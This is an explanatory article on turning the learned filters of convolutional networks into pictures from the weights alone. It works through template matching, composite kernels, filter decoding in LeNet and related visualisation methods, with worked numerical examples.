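# Visualising learned convolutional filters without data or optimisation

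## What does a convolutional filter compute, and why can only the first layer be displayed directly?

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers to produce a score for each class it has learned to recognise. Filters do most of the computation. They are small grids of numbers (weights), set by training, that the network applies at every position of a layer's input. Displaying the first layer's filters as images shows small edges and patches of colour, which helps reveal what the classifier has learned. Filters from any later layer look like noise when displayed the same way. Several families of methods try to turn the later filters into pictures, and one does so from the trained weights alone, without showing the network an image or using optimisation to search for one. The arithmetic of a single filter explains why direct display works only for the first layer.

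### From pixels to class scores

LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, has few enough parts to go through one by one. In the version that Rafegas and Vanrell (2015), in *Understanding learned CNN features through Filter Decoding with Substitution*, examined, the input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 such digits. The first layer has 20 filters of 5 by 5 weights. The network lays a filter over a 5 by 5 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. Then it moves the filter along by a pixel and does the same again. The results form a new grid of 24 by 24 values, an activation map, and the 20 maps together are the layer's output channels. For filter *k* at position (*u*, *v*) the sum is

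$$z_k(u,v) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_k(i,j,c)\, x(u+i,\, v+j,\, c)$$

where *x* is the input, *b* the bias, and *i* and *j* run over the rows and columns of the filter. The index *c* runs over the input's channels. A grey image has one channel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), so a filter for colour images has three slices of weights. A unit is one output channel of a layer, taken at one position where position matters.

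Mathematicians would call this operation cross-correlation, because true convolution first flips the filter left to right and top to bottom. Rafegas and Vanrell point out that the vast majority of vision libraries implement correlation but call it convolution. Correlation is convenient for viewing filters because the pattern in the weights has the same orientation as the pattern it matches in the image.

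Applying the same weights everywhere also keeps their number small, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts first among the benefits of convolution. LeNet's first layer has 520 weights and biases, whereas a layer with a separate weight from every pixel to every output value would need about nine million.

After the first convolution, max pooling divides each map into 2 by 2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, which shrinks a 24 by 24 map to 12 by 12. A second convolution follows, with 50 filters of 5 by 5 that each span all 20 channels, and then another pooling step. A third convolution has 500 filters of 4 by 4, each large enough to cover the whole remaining map. Next, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero; its on or off state is called the ReLU gate. Ten final filters each take a weighted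 sum of the 500 values to produce the class scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. This LeNet has only one ReLU, whereas most classifiers have one after nearly every convolution, so it is an easy case for any method that ignores the ReLU.

A unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, grows with depth. A unit in LeNet's first layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels. A unit in the second convolution takes as input a 5 by 5 block of pooled values. Each pooled value depends on 6 by 6 pixels, and the regions for neighbouring values are offset by two pixels, so the receptive field is 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 pixels wide. By the third convolution it is 28 pixels wide and covers the full image.

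### The response as a match to a template

At each position, a convolutional filter computes the inner product of its weights and the patch of input it covers, then adds a bias. The inner product is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. For example, a 3 by 3 filter in which each row is −1, 0, 1, with a bias of zero, detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Its responses to a few patches, with 0 for black and larger numbers for brighter pixels, are as follows.

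| Patch | Rows, top to bottom | Length | Response | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, bright on the right | 0 1 1 / 0 1 1 / 0 1 1 | √6 | 3 | 3 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | √6 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, bright on the left | 1 1 0 / 1 1 0 / 1 1 0 | √6 | −3 | 0 |
| The filter itself | −1 0 1 / −1 0 1 / −1 0 1 | √6 | 6 | 6 |
| First patch at four times the contrast | 0 4 4 / 0 4 4 / 0 4 4 | 4√6 | 12 | 12 |
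| One bright spot | 0 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first two patches contain the same number of bright pixels. Only their arrangement differs, and the filter gives 3 for one and nothing for the other. Length here means the square root of the sum of squared entries, and it enters through the identity

$$w \cdot x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$$

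in which θ is the angle between the filter and the patch, both treated as vectors. The inequality on the right is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It becomes an equality only when the patch is a positive multiple of the filter, so among all inputs of a given length the one that drives the filter hardest is a scaled copy of the filter. For inputs of length √6 the ceiling is 6, and the filter itself reaches it. (Its negative entries are less odd than they look, since many networks subtract the average training image from each input, and a negative value then means darker than average.)

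The inner product is guaranteed to be largest for a patch that matches the filter's pattern only if all patches have the same length. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) omits this condition when it explains first-layer filters as template matching and states that the inner product is largest when the two vectors are the same. The high-contrast patch in the table scores 12, twice as much as the filter's own pattern, though it matches the pattern no better than the first patch does.

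A template is a pattern whose inner product with the input approximates a unit's response. In the first layer, the weights are themselves the template, and the approximation is exact before the bias and the ReLU. The response alone doesn't reveal the pattern that produced it, since the lone bright spot and the vertical edge both score 3. In *Contour and Texture Analysis for Image Segmentation*, Malik, Belongie and colleagues (2001) call this a fundamental and well-recognised problem with linear filters, because they respond to almost any stimulus, and a strong response from an edge filter may come from a high-contrast bar in a different place and orientation. A picture of a filter therefore shows its best match, but not the many other inputs that can activate it.

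### Why the weights stop being pictures after the first layer

The best-known display of first-layer filters comes from AlexNet, the network that *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 by 3 weights. The three slices of each filter multiply the red, green and blue values of the image, so they can be shown as the red, green and blue values of a tiny picture. Some weights are negative, so they must first be rescaled to the range a screen can show. The 96 pictures contain light–dark edges at many angles and pairs of opposing colours, such as blue against orange and pink against green. These patterns are easier to see because AlexNet's filters are unusually big. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning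 Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, note that 11 by 11 weights are enough to make out a pattern.

Many networks have first-layer filters that contain oriented edges and, for colour inputs, opposing colours, but Shahroudnejad overstates this by claiming that they always do, whatever the architecture and the training data. *The Shape of Events* (2026) displays all 64 first-layer filters of several versions of ResNet-34, a much deeper classifier, and finds among them edge detectors that resemble Gabor filters (striped waves that fade out towards the border of the patch). *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared a network under four learning rules and with no training at all, using CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour photographs. All five versions had first-layer filters made of opposing colour patches, with few if any oriented edges.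 A score for how Gabor-like the filters were averaged 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 for random weights, with standard deviations of about 0.5. Coloured patches are therefore weak evidence that a small network has learned anything, since the random filters had them too.

The second layer poses a different difficulty, because its weights can be interpreted only by a reader who knows what the input channels represent. Suppose the first layer has only two filters, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, and a second-layer filter detects the upper left corner of a bright square. It needs a horizontal edge running off to the right and a vertical edge running down. Its weights could then be two 3 by 3 slices, one for each first-layer filter. The horizontal-edge slice would have a single 1 towards the right, the vertical-edge slice would have a single 1 towards the bottom, and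 all the other weights would be zero. Printed out, the slices are two grey squares with one bright cell each, and nothing in them looks like a corner.

Real second layers have many more than two input channels. Shahroudnejad reproduces the weights of one from a demonstration network for CIFAR-10, with 20 filters of 5 by 5 by 16. Sixteen slices cannot be shown as the three colour channels of one image, so the display consists of 320 separate grey squares, each showing one filter's weights on one first-layer channel. The filters in LeNet's second convolution have 20 slices, and those in its third have 50. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues write that the meaning of the channels is lost in the hidden layers. One remedy they describe is to label the input and output channels with pictures from another visualisation method, but they object that this only moves the problem from the weights to those pictures.

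Replacing each channel with the pattern it detects and adding up the results turns a second-layer filter into a picture in pixels, which is roughly what Rafegas and Vanrell's method does. This deals with the unfamiliar channels, but the ReLU and pooling steps prevent the picture from being exact. In the table above, the ReLU outputs zero for both the horizontal edge and the reversed vertical edge, so the second layer receives the same input for both, and no single set of pixel weights can reproduce that behaviour for every image. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that pictures of hidden-layer weights may mislead for this reason, and they say this is why AlexNet's makers showed only the first layer.

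### Edges, strokes and textons

An edge is a local boundary between lighter and darker regions, or between regions of different colour. A stroke is a short, thin line segment, such as those in a handwritten digit. It needs a different filter from an edge because it has the same background on both sides, and so consists of two edges back to back, with opposite signs. The −1, 0, 1 filter gives zero when centred on a vertical stroke one pixel wide (0 1 0 in every row), while a filter with rows −1, 2, −1 gives 6. Malik and colleagues call the edge filter odd-symmetric and the line filter even-symmetric. They add that edges in photographs are seldom clean steps, because shading and light reflected between surfaces mix in peaks and ramps. Their contour detector squares the outputs of an odd and an even filter of the same orientation and adds them, so it responds to both edges and lines.

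Earlier research on human vision also used the term "texton". Bela Julesz, who studied vision at Bell Laboratories, showed people pairs of textures with identical second-order statistics. Roughly, this means that two points a given distance and direction apart have the same chance of any given combination of brightnesses in both textures. Viewers could still tell some pairs apart at a glance. In *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons*, Julesz (1981) concluded that the eye must rely in such cases on conspicuous local features, which he called textons, citing his own 1980 work. A later account of the theory, in *Micropattern properties and presentation conditions influencing visual texture discrimination*, lists elongated blobs, the free ends of lines, and line crossings as the kinds of texton.

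These were verbal descriptions of features in simple line drawings, and they gave no method for finding a texton in a photograph. *Textons, Contours and Regions* (Malik, Belongie and colleagues, 1999) supplied a method by redefining textons as combinations of filter outputs that frequently occur together. The fuller 2001 version uses 40 hand-designed filters, of which 36 are oriented (odd and even, at three scales and six orientations) and four are round. Every pixel yields a list of 40 responses. K-means clustering sorts these lists into groups (25 in the published examples), and the centre of each group is a texton. To display a texton, Malik and colleagues solved by least squares for the image patch that would produce its 40 responses. For a picture of polka dots, many of the patches were dark spots in slightly different positions, and some were faint edges and bars. For a photograph of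 a penguin on rocks, the patches showed edges of various orientations and fragments of rock texture.

The word "texton", when applied to the filters of a neural network, usually means simply a small pattern that repeats to form a texture. A network template that looks like a texton is not evidence about human vision, and it was not produced by clustering.

### Methods with and without images, with and without a search

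*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) divides the ways of studying a single unit into dataset-centric methods, which need a trained network and images to run through it, and network-centric methods, which need only the network. The simplest dataset-centric method displays the images to which a unit responds most strongly. Another, the deconvnet, projects a unit's activation for a given image back to pixels through transposed filters. The paper classes activation maximisation as network-centric. This method starts from an initial input and changes it step by step along the gradient until the unit responds strongly.

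Yosinski and colleagues give an example of why it matters whether a method depends on images. One unit in the fifth convolutional layer of their network responded most to dog faces, and none of the nine training images that excited it most contained flowers. They noticed on live video that it also responded to flowers, and the images from activation maximisation partly showed this. This is only one unit, which they picked, but it shows how a ranking of images can hide a second feature that a unit responds to.

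Whether a method searches is separate from whether it needs images. Activation maximisation needs no images but does search, repeatedly improving an input until some stopping point. The deconvnet needs an image but does not search, since one pass back through the layers gives the result. Inversion, which Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) study in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, needs an image and also searches. It starts from the network's internal representation of the image and looks for a picture that would produce the same representation. Weight-only templates need neither images nor a search. Rafegas and Vanrell computed theirs from the filters in a fixed number of steps and used the MNIST images only afterwards, to check the results.

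| | Computes the picture | Searches for the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Needs images | Top-ranked images; deconvnet | Inversion |
| Needs only the network | First-layer display; weight-only templates | Activation maximisation from noise |

Versions of the same method can belong in different cells of the table. Shahroudnejad describes one version of activation maximisation that starts from an average of real images, and another that generates its pictures with a second network trained on images. Neither belongs in the lower right cell with the basic version, although all three use the same gradient ascent.

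Other classifications group these methods differently. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) sorts them by purpose and algorithm into input modification (cover part of an image and see what changes), deconvolutional methods and input reconstruction. Input reconstruction includes both activation maximisation and inversion, so it mixes methods that need an image with methods that do not. Weight-only templates do not clearly fit any of the three classes. The deconvolutional class comes closest, because its methods also work backwards through the filters, but they start from an activation caused by a particular image.

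## How can a deep filter be turned into an image from the weights alone?

Each weight in a second-layer filter multiplies the output of one first-layer filter at one position. We can therefore replace each weight with a copy of that first-layer filter, scaled by the weight and placed at its position. The sum of these copies is an image in pixels. If there is no ReLU or pooling step between the two layers, this image is an exact template for the second-layer unit. Repeating the procedure layer by layer extends the method to filters at any depth, but it must ignore or replace the nonlinear steps between layers.

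### Two convolutions as one

Suppose that the first layer produces channel *c* with the filter $w^{(1)}_c$, and that a second-layer filter $w^{(2)}_k$ takes these channels directly as its input. The two responses are

$$h_c(u,v)=b^{(1)}_c+\sum_d\sum_{i,j}w^{(1)}_c(i,j,d)\,x(u+i,\,v+j,\,d)$$

$$z_k(u,v)=b^{(2)}_k+\sum_c\sum_{p,q}w^{(2)}_k(p,q,c)\,h_c(u+p,\,v+q)$$

where *d* runs over the colour channels of the image *x*. Inserting the first formula into the second and collecting all the terms that multiply the same pixel gives

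$$z_k(u,v)=B_k+\sum_d\sum_{m,n}T_k(m,n,d)\,x(u+m,\,v+n,\,d)$$

$$T_k(m,n,d)=\sum_c\sum_{p,q}w^{(2)}_k(p,q,c)\,w^{(1)}_c(m-p,\,n-q,\,d)$$

with $w^{(1)}_c$ counting as zero outside its own grid. The formula for $z_k$ now has the form of a single convolutional layer, and $T_k$, the composite kernel, is the unit's template. The minus signs mean that the two sets of weights combine by convolution in the mathematicians' sense, even though each layer on its own computes a correlation. The biases merge into one number, $B_k$, which raises or lowers the response without changing the picture.

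If the first- and second-layer filters are $k_1$ and $k_2$ pixels wide, the composite is $k_1+k_2-1$ pixels wide, so two layers of 3 by 3 filters give a 5 by 5 composite. If the first layer has a stride of $s_1$, meaning it moves its filter $s_1$ pixels at a time, the width becomes $(k_2-1)s_1+k_1$.

Engineers use the same identity to make networks faster. *DepthShrinker* (2022) and *LayerMerge* (2024) describe removing some of the activation functions between layers and then merging neighbouring convolutions into one, which has a larger kernel. *LayerMerge* calls this growth a fundamental limitation, because a larger kernel takes longer to apply, which offsets the time saved by merging. Visualisation depends on the growth, because the kernel must cover the unit's whole receptive field. *DepthShrinker* also points out that the merged layer's input channels depend only on the first layer,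 whatever lies in between. A template for a colour network therefore always has three slices and can be displayed like a first-layer filter, even if the deep filter has hundreds of slices.

*From Deep to Shallow* (2026) leaves batch normalisation out of the algebra because it rescales each channel with constants that are fixed after training, and so folds into the neighbouring convolution. Zero padding is harder to handle. Many networks surround each layer's output with zeros before the next convolution, so a unit near the border takes in zeros where the composite kernel assumes first-layer responses. The template is therefore exact only for units far enough from the border.

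### A corner from two edges

The detector for the upper left corner of a bright square can now be worked out in numbers. The first layer has the familiar vertical-edge filter, *V*, and a filter *H* for horizontal edges that are bright below:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each of the detector's two slices holds a single 1, in the middle of the bottom row for *V* and at the right end of the middle row for *H*. The composite kernel therefore consists of one copy of *V*, moved two rows down and one column right, and one copy of *H*, moved one row down and two columns right:

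$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&-1&-1&-1\\0&-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&1&2&1\\0&-1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A dark line runs along the top and down the left side, with brighter values inside it. The corner is now visible, unlike in the two nearly empty slices.

For an image with ones in the lower right 3 by 3 block and zeros elsewhere, the inner product with *T* is 6. Applying the layers one at a time also gives 6, because *V* and *H* each give 3 at the positions the second layer uses, and that layer adds the two responses.

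### Weighted sums in deep belief networks

Researchers drew second-layer units in this way before convolutional classifiers became popular. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, trained a two-layer deep belief network, a kind of network that learns to model its data without any labels. The data were 100,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels from photographs. The first layer had 400 units, each with a weight for every pixel of the patch. These units do not slide across the image, so nothing needs shifting and the composite kernel reduces to a weighted sum,

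$$t=\sum_c v_c\,w_c=v^\top W$$

where $w_c$ is the filter of first-layer unit *c*, $v_c$ is the weight from that unit to the second-layer unit, and *W* is the matrix with the $w_c$ as its rows.

Lee and colleagues displayed 200 second-layer units as such sums, each next to the few first-layer filters with the strongest weights. Some sums showed aligned edges forming a longer contour, and others showed corners and junctions. The training method helped keep the sums legible. It penalised units for being active too often, which left most second-layer weights close to zero and only a few large. In another display, the sum included only the three strongest filters.

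Lee and colleagues also compared some of the pictures with the units' behaviour. They showed the network drawings of two lines meeting at various angles and recorded the responses after the logistic function, the S-shaped nonlinearity this network uses instead of a ReLU. Each of the four units in the published example responded most when its strongest first-layer filters lined up with the drawing. Four is a small sample, but they describe these units as fairly typical.

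A related experiment by the same group shows that a picture that seems to use only weights can still depend on training data. They first compressed each MNIST digit image to 69 numbers using principal component analysis with whitening. The first-layer weights then applied to those 69 numbers instead of pixels, so drawing them required a matrix that reverses the compression. That matrix is a fixed part of the system, like the filters, but it is computed from the training images, and the pictures can't be drawn without it.

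Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, compared the weighted sum with two other methods. They report that Lee and co-workers had by then extended the weighted sum to a third layer, by weighting the second-layer pictures and again keeping the largest weights. Erhan and colleagues objected that nobody knew how to choose the number of filters automatically, that keeping only a few could give a misleading picture, and that the method bypassed the nonlinearities. The composite kernel keeps every filter, so only the objection about nonlinearities still applies to it.

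The comparison covered second-layer units of deep belief networks, 36 from a network for MNIST digits and 144 from one for photographic patches of 12 by 12 pixels. Each unit received three pictures:

- For the weighted sum, Erhan and colleagues kept 100 first-layer filters, a number that they call subjective.
- For sampling, they fixed the unit's value at 1, let the network generate many inputs, and averaged them. This requires a network that can generate data, which an ordinary classifier cannot do.
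- For activation maximisation, they ran the search from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation.

On digits, the averaged samples almost always looked like one digit or two superimposed. Activation maximisation gave sharper patterns, and the weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of them. None of the three methods passed training images through the network to make its pictures, but activation maximisation did use one number from the data, the average length of the training examples, to which Erhan and colleagues rescaled the candidate after each step.

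They preferred activation maximisation, but admitted that they had no objective measure and were judging by eye. Sharpness is a weak criterion here because a sharp picture may match the input that activates a unit most and still predict the unit's responses to ordinary inputs badly. They did not test for this. On larger patches (20 by 20 pixels), activation maximisation no longer converged on one pattern, and the averaged samples became uninterpretable. A weighted sum always gives one picture, so it cannot show that a unit has no single preferred pattern.

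Erhan and colleagues also found a link between the sum and the search. If the second-layer activation is $h=v^\top\sigma(Wx)$, with σ the logistic function, then its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}=v^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(Wx)\big)\,W$$

The diagonal matrix holds the slope of σ for each first-layer unit. The slope is close to zero when a unit is saturated, meaning its input is so strongly positive or negative that σ is nearly flat. If no units saturate, the gradient points roughly along the weighted sum $v^\top W$. For a blank image (*x* = 0), all the slopes equal ¼ and the directions match exactly. The first step of gradient ascent from a blank image would therefore produce a multiple of the weighted sum, and only later steps would depart from it.

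### Filter decoding, step by step

Convolutional classifiers add two complications, since their filters slide over the image and pooling layers shrink the maps in between. Rafegas and Vanrell handled both in their method, filter decoding, which works down from the chosen filter to the pixels:

1. Start with the filter's own weights, one slice for each channel of the layer below.
2. At a pooling layer, enlarge each slice to twice its width and height.
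3. At a convolutional layer, replace each value in a slice with a copy of the filter that produces that slice's channel, multiplied by the value.
4. Add the copies wherever they overlap.
5. Add up the results from all the slices, and continue to the next layer down until the values refer to pixels.

The algorithm has a rule for convolution and a rule for pooling but none for the ReLU, which it simply skips.

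A one-dimensional example shows the steps. Suppose the first layer has the filter (−1, 1), followed by pooling in pairs and then a second-layer filter (2, −1). Repeating each value of the second-layer filter enlarges it to (2, 2, −1, −1). Replacing these values with scaled copies of (−1, 1) gives (−2, 2), (−2, 2), (1, −1) and (1, −1), each starting one pixel after the last. Their sum is the template (−2, 0, 3, 0, −1). For five pixels $x_0$ to $x_4$, the first layer computes the four differences between neighbours. If pooling added the values in each pair, it would give $x_2-x_0$ and $x_4-x_2$, and the second layer would give $2(x_2-x_0)-(x_4-x_2)=-2x_0+3x_2-x_4$, which matches the template. The real network takes the larger value in each pair, so the template is exact for a slightly different network that adds the two values instead.

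Rafegas and Vanrell count pooling and ReLU steps as layers in their LeNet, so its four convolutions are layers 1, 3, 5 and 7.

| Step, from the top down | Layer 3 filter | Layer 5 filter | Layer 7 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 × 5, 20 slices | 4 × 4, 50 slices | 1 × 1, 500 slices |
| Insert layer 5 filters | – | – | 4 × 4, 50 slices |
| Enlarge for second pooling | – | 8 × 8, 50 slices | 8 × 8, 50 slices |
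| Insert layer 3 filters | – | 12 × 12, 20 slices | 12 × 12, 20 slices |
| Enlarge for first pooling | 10 × 10, 20 slices | 24 × 24, 20 slices | 24 × 24, 20 slices |
| Insert layer 1 filters | 14 × 14, one slice | 28 × 28, one slice | 28 × 28, one slice |

Each insertion widens the slices by the width of the inserted filter minus one, as with the composite kernel. The paper's text leaves out the minus one, but the published pictures are 14 and 28 pixels wide, not the 15 and 31 that its formula would give. The published widths match the units' receptive fields. A template from layer 5 or 7 is as large as a digit image, so a single inner product with the image estimates the response.

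The published pseudocode adds up the slices only at the end, while the table adds them after each layer. For a layer 7 filter, the pseudocode has to carry 500 × 50 × 20 = 500,000 separate maps down to the pixels. Every step is linear, so adding after each layer gives the same picture with far less computation. The last line of the pseudocode also sums over the channels of the input image. This makes no difference for grey digits, but it would turn a colour network's template grey, so the red, green and blue sums have to stay separate there.

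The construction favours the middle of the picture. A layer 3 template is the sum of 2,000 small patches, 100 for each of 20 channels. A pixel near the centre of the 14 by 14 square lies under 25 patches per channel and receives 500 contributions in total, while a corner pixel receives 20. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that when many layers of random weights are stacked with no nonlinearity, the variance of the composite weights follows a roughly Gaussian bell shape. The full width of the receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers *n*, but the width of the bell grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. In the paper's experiments the width grew as *n* to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Training can change this, and the effective receptive field was observed to grow as a network learns.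 Still, a strong centre and a faint border in a deep template are not enough to show that the network has learned to favour the centre, because random weights produce them too.

### Substitution and transposed convolution

Step 3, which Rafegas and Vanrell call substitution, is identical to the convolution with transposed filters used in earlier work. They present it as an alternative, arguing that convolving with a transposed filter only roughly approximates inverting a layer and that substitution is a better approximation.

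To see why, write a convolutional layer without its bias as a matrix *A* that multiplies the input. Each row of *A* produces one output value, so it contains the filter's weights in the columns for the pixels that the filter covers at that position, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a map of values *y* by the transposed matrix gives

$$A^\top y=\sum_r y_r\,a_r$$

where $a_r$ is row *r* of *A*, that is, the filter laid down at position *r*. The result is a sum of copies of the filter, each scaled by the value at its position, and that is what substitution computes.

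The confusion probably comes from the flip. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the deconvnet's transposed filters as the original filters flipped vertically and horizontally, which sounds different from pasting in upright copies. But correlating a filter with a single 1 surrounded by zeros produces the filter backwards, so (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, 2, 1). Flipping the filter first cancels this reversal and gives an upright copy, (1, 2, 3). Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the deconvnet's convolution step as a sum of maps convolved with flipped filters, and this sum matches steps 3 to 5 term by term.

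Transposition doesn't invert a layer, as Rafegas and Vanrell say, and neither does substitution. For example, the filter (−1, 1) turns the input (0, 1, 0) into (1, −1), and substituting scaled copies of the filter back in gives (−1, 2, −1) instead of the input. But a template does not need an inverse. If *A* and *C* are the matrices of two successive layers, the response of unit *k* is row *k* of *CA* times the image, so the template is $A^\top C^\top e_k$, where $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 for unit *k* and zeros elsewhere. The transposes follow from the definition of a template and involve no approximation unless there is a nonlinear step.

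In their supplement, Rafegas and Vanrell describe a small network they built by hand to recognise eight letter-like characters. They fed each decoded top-layer filter to the network as an image, and the matching filter always gave the highest activation. They count this as evidence for substitution as an inverse, but any good template should pass the test, because among inputs of equal length a linear unit responds most to its own template. The result supports treating the pictures as templates, at least for a simple hand-built network, but doesn't show whether substitution is an inverse.

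Unlike filter decoding, the deconvnet needs an image to start from. On the way down, it puts values back at the positions where the maxima occurred for that image, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches, whereas filter decoding enlarges every slice in the same way. The deconvnet also sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, while filter decoding keeps them.

A network without max pooling has no switches, so a deconvnet for it needs no image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, trained such a network on ImageNet, with 12 convolutional layers and strides in place of pooling. They obtained recognisable patterns for the filters of the first three layers. The pictures for higher layers showed no sharp structure, which they attributed to invariance, since a higher unit responds to many versions of a pattern and no single image can represent them all.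 Their pictures are similar to the composite kernel, but their method sets negative values to zero. This removes all the negative weights of the chosen filter before the next step down, so the picture leaves out whatever lowers the unit's response. The failure in higher layers is therefore a reason for caution about weight-only pictures in general, but it does not show how well a composite kernel would have worked on the same network.

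### The gradient with every gate open

Any deep-learning library can compute a composite kernel without special code, because the kernel is a gradient. With a ReLU between the two layers, and a grey image to save an index, the gradient of the second-layer response is

$$\frac{\partial z_k(u,v)}{\partial x(u+m,\,v+n)}=\sum_c\sum_{p,q}w^{(2)}_k(p,q,c)\;g_c(u+p,\,v+q)\;w^{(1)}_c(m-p,\,n-q)$$

where $g_c$ is the ReLU gate, equal to 1 when the first-layer response is positive and 0 otherwise. The image enters this formula only through the gates. Setting all of them to 1 turns the right-hand side into $T_k(m,n)$, the composite kernel. More layers add more gates to each product, and holding them all open removes them in the same way.

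The corner filter shows the effect of a closed gate. On the image of the bright corner, both edge filters respond positively, so both gates are open and the gradient is the full template *T*. A second image contains a vertical edge that fades towards the bottom, with zeros in the left two columns and the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 running down each of the other three. The vertical-edge filter gives 6 at its position, and the horizontal-edge filter gives −6 because the brightness falls instead of rising. Applying the template to this image therefore gives 6 − 6 = 0. In the network, the ReLU blocks the −6, so the unit responds with 6 and the gradient is the copy of *V* alone.

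Max pooling needs a similar replacement. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a gradient passes through a convolution as a convolution with the flipped filter, and through a max-pooling layer only at the position of each maximum, as in the deconvnet. Those positions depend on the image, so a weight-only template must replace max pooling with a fixed operation. Adding the four values in each block sends the gradient back to all four positions equally, which is the same as enlarging a slice by repeating its values. Averaging them gives the same picture at a quarter of the strength. Rafegas and Vanrell also tried bilinear and bicubic interpolation, which enlarge more smoothly and correspond to fixed weighted averages over wider neighbourhoods.

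A decoded filter equals the gradient of a modified network that has the same weights but keeps every ReLU gate open and replaces max pooling with a fixed linear operation. This network's gradient is the same for every input. Luo and colleagues use this property in their analysis, noting that the derivative of a linear network depends only on its weights. They compute the derivative by placing a 1 at one output position and zeros at all the others, then propagating backwards. The program still needs an input to run, but a blank image is enough, so the method remains data-independent.

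Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call the same shortcut "expanded weights". They take gradients through a model while ignoring each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. They mainly use this to connect two hidden layers that are not adjacent, for instance across a bottleneck layer, which squeezes the information into fewer channels and is hard to interpret on its own. They then need other pictures to explain what the earlier hidden layer represents, which would be unnecessary if the gradient ran all the way to the pixels. They mention that the method works without knowing how the program stores its weights. They also found that expanding across many layers usually gives smooth shapes, which they compare to electron orbitals and do not claim to understand. The bell-shaped spread that Luo and colleagues derived for repeated convolution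 may partly explain these shapes.

Each filter beyond the first layer takes one backward pass. In LeNet, the 20 first-layer filters need no work and the other 560 need a pass each. Activation maximisation needs a forward and a backward pass for every step of its search, and Erhan and colleagues ran nine searches per unit. It also needs a step size and a stopping rule, whereas the only choice in a weight-only template is the replacement for max pooling. For a whole layer, it can take less computation to work upwards, as Lee's group did, by computing the 50 layer 3 templates once and assembling all 500 layer 5 templates from shifted and weighted copies of them. The images are the same because the order of the additions does not matter.

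## What do the templates look like from layer to layer?

In Rafegas and Vanrell's LeNet, the templates change from short edges in the first convolution to whole digits in the last. The researchers published decoded filters from all four convolutions and named the shapes they saw.

| Layer | Filters printed | Size in pixels | Shapes, as Rafegas and Vanrell name them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 5 × 5 | Mostly oriented edges |
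| 3 | 50 of 50 | 14 × 14 | Bars, corners, terminators (free ends of lines) and crossings |
| 5 | 7 of 500 | 28 × 28 | Different versions of the digit 5 |
| 7 | 10 of 10 | 28 × 28 | One pattern for each digit |

The templates are calculated from the weights, but the names in the last column are a matter of judgement. Rafegas and Vanrell give no rule for telling a bar from an edge and do not count how many layer 3 templates show each shape. For layers 5 and 7, they also print thresholded copies, which highlight the strongly positive and negative areas and make the digits easier to recognise.

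The names for layer 3 nearly match the textons listed in research on human vision. But MNIST digits have no texture, so in LeNet these shapes are parts of characters.

The layer 5 templates should be read with the most caution, because only seven of the 500 are printed and Rafegas and Vanrell chose filters that all respond strongly to images of a 5. Each template is computed without data, but they used images to choose which ones to print, and the other 493 may be less legible. For each of the seven, they compared the digit that excites the real unit most with the digit that has the largest inner product with the template. Both were 5s written in a similar way, which suggests that a template can capture a particular style of 5, at least for these filters.

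In layer 7, each template can act as a classifier on its own. Rafegas and Vanrell found the MNIST image with the highest response to each template and arranged all the responses in a ten by ten grid, which peaks along the diagonal. They take this as a good match between template and class. Part of the result is guaranteed, because each image was chosen for having the highest response to one template. The grid can only show whether each chosen image belongs to the right class, and one image per template, out of 70,000, is little evidence about the rest.

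Adding the same number to all ten scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If the scores were exactly the inner products of the input with the templates, adding the same picture to all ten templates would not change any prediction. A dark area in the template for 3 is therefore informative only in comparison with the same area in the other nine.

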